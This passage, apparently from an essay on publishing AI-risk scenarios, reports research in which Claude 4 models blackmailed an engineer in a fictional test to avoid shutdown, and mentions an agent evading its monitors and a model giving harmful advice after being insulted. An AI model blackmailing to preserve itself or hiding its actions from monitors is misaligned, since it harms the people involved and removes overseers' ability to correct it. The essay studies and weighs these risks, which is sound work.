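Anthropic has evidence from more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid a shutdown. They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not taught the models how to act as agents. The models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what they expected an AI in such a story to do. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the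 tests when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. They described the AI character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, but the researchers don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

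The experiment shows that good stories can help, but it is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the original problem. Kutasov and colleagues think the models most likely learned their expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without it.

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, argues that anything the group writes is "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the other stories about good and bad AI. The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this. They added about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of text about bad AI to the main training. A 50,000-word scenario has roughly 67,000 tokens, so it would take about 75,000 of them to match that. A famous scenario has more influence than its length suggests, because people quote and discuss it, but probably not 75,000 times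 more.

AI Futures Project also argues that if the effect proves important, companies should clean their training data, since nobody could persuade the whole world to stop discussing misalignment. The responsibility does belong with companies, because they choose what their models are trained on and authors have no say in whether or when a company uses their stories.

Balancing the data with good examples seems to work better than filtering out discussion of AI. In the experiment, balancing reduced misaligned choices far more, and doing both worked about as well as balancing alone. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and a model can't learn from such choices if it never reads about them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes this approach further by putting examples of the desired character into the training text from the start.

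Filtering also has a more basic problem, because harmful lessons can come from text that has nothing to do with AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on short stories in which a helper gives good advice until someone insults them, and then gives harmful advice. After this training, an assistant gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but recommended bypassing the breaker after a rude message. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that learned harmless facts about someone's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Even a very thorough check of the training data would have found nothing wrong.

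Balancing therefore addresses much of the worry about stories, if companies do it and it keeps working on more capable models. It addresses less of the worry about technical details that an AI system could use. Tice and colleagues warn that a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when they are watching. They think filtering such text may still be necessary. An author who describes a monitoring system should treat that description much like information that could help a human attacker.

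### Frightening people

According to Forlini, Taylor Lorenz objected to Jacob Coxon's warnings partly because she thought such general claims would only increase fear and lead to "terrible policy". Lorenz has a point about policy. A legislator who knows only that AI might kill everyone has little basis for choosing between a total ban and a minor reporting rule. After reading about AI agents in control rooms, the same legislator can propose that utilities keep staff who can run the grid by hand. But a detailed story can also lead to bad policy if it persuades governments to prepare for the wrong danger.

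In the most serious recent example of violence, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April 2026. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to court documents described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the document also appeared to name the heads of other AI companies.

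Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, among other crimes, and he pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer told journalists in July that he had acute psychosis at the time. The document suggests that fear of extinction played a part, but it doesn't show how much, and the court had not yet tested the evidence.

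These reports also don't say which warnings he had read or how detailed they were. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also warns about AI, condemned the attack. Altman wrote that fear about AI "is justified" but asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

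One attack can't show whether detail makes violence more or less likely, and there are reasons to expect either. Bostrom warns that a vivid description can stir feelings that dry prose would not, which he calls an evocation hazard. A story that blames real people also gives an angry reader someone to attack. On the other hand, a pathway with several points where people could intervene gives a frightened reader something lawful to work for, such as a new safety rule, while a bare warning that everyone will soon die does not.

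The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount. Explaining how a danger arises and how people could prevent it should make readers feel less helpless, while describing the deaths at length or naming a villain is more likely to increase fear and anger. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Field's comparison of texts involved only AI experts and did not measure anger or willingness to use violence.

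### A test before publishing

Before publishing a pathway, an author can ask two questions about each detail: who gains from it, and would the argument survive without it?

In one pathway, an AI agent blacks out a region whose grid staff have lost the habit of running the grid by hand. The author should keep the detail about the staff because utilities can respond to it by training them, and because the argument needs it, since skilled staff might prevent the blackout. If the pathway also names a real town with a worn power line, the author should remove the name, which would mainly help an attacker and isn't needed for the argument. The author should tell the utility about the line privately.

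If an intruder tricks the agent into overloading the line, readers need to know that this is possible, but they don't need the message the intruder used. The author can send that message to the agent's developer and describe only the stage in public. If the agent also hides its actions, the author need only write that it evaded its monitors, without explaining how. If a manager in the story cut the repair budget, the author can give the manager an invented name. *AI 2027* similarly calls its leading company OpenBrain, though this gives limited protection because readers can guess which real companies it resembles.

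Deciding what to publish is difficult when a detail would help an attacker but the argument depends on it. The author can show the detail to a few specialists and publish their conclusion. This weakens the public argument, because readers have to trust people whose reasoning they can't check, but it may be better than publishing the detail.

Authors should also be wary of deciding alone whether to publish. If ten people independently think of the same dangerous pathway, the one who worries least may publish it, however careful the other nine are. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. An author who is sure a detail is harmless should therefore ask a few people who know the subject, including someone likely to disagree, before publishing it.
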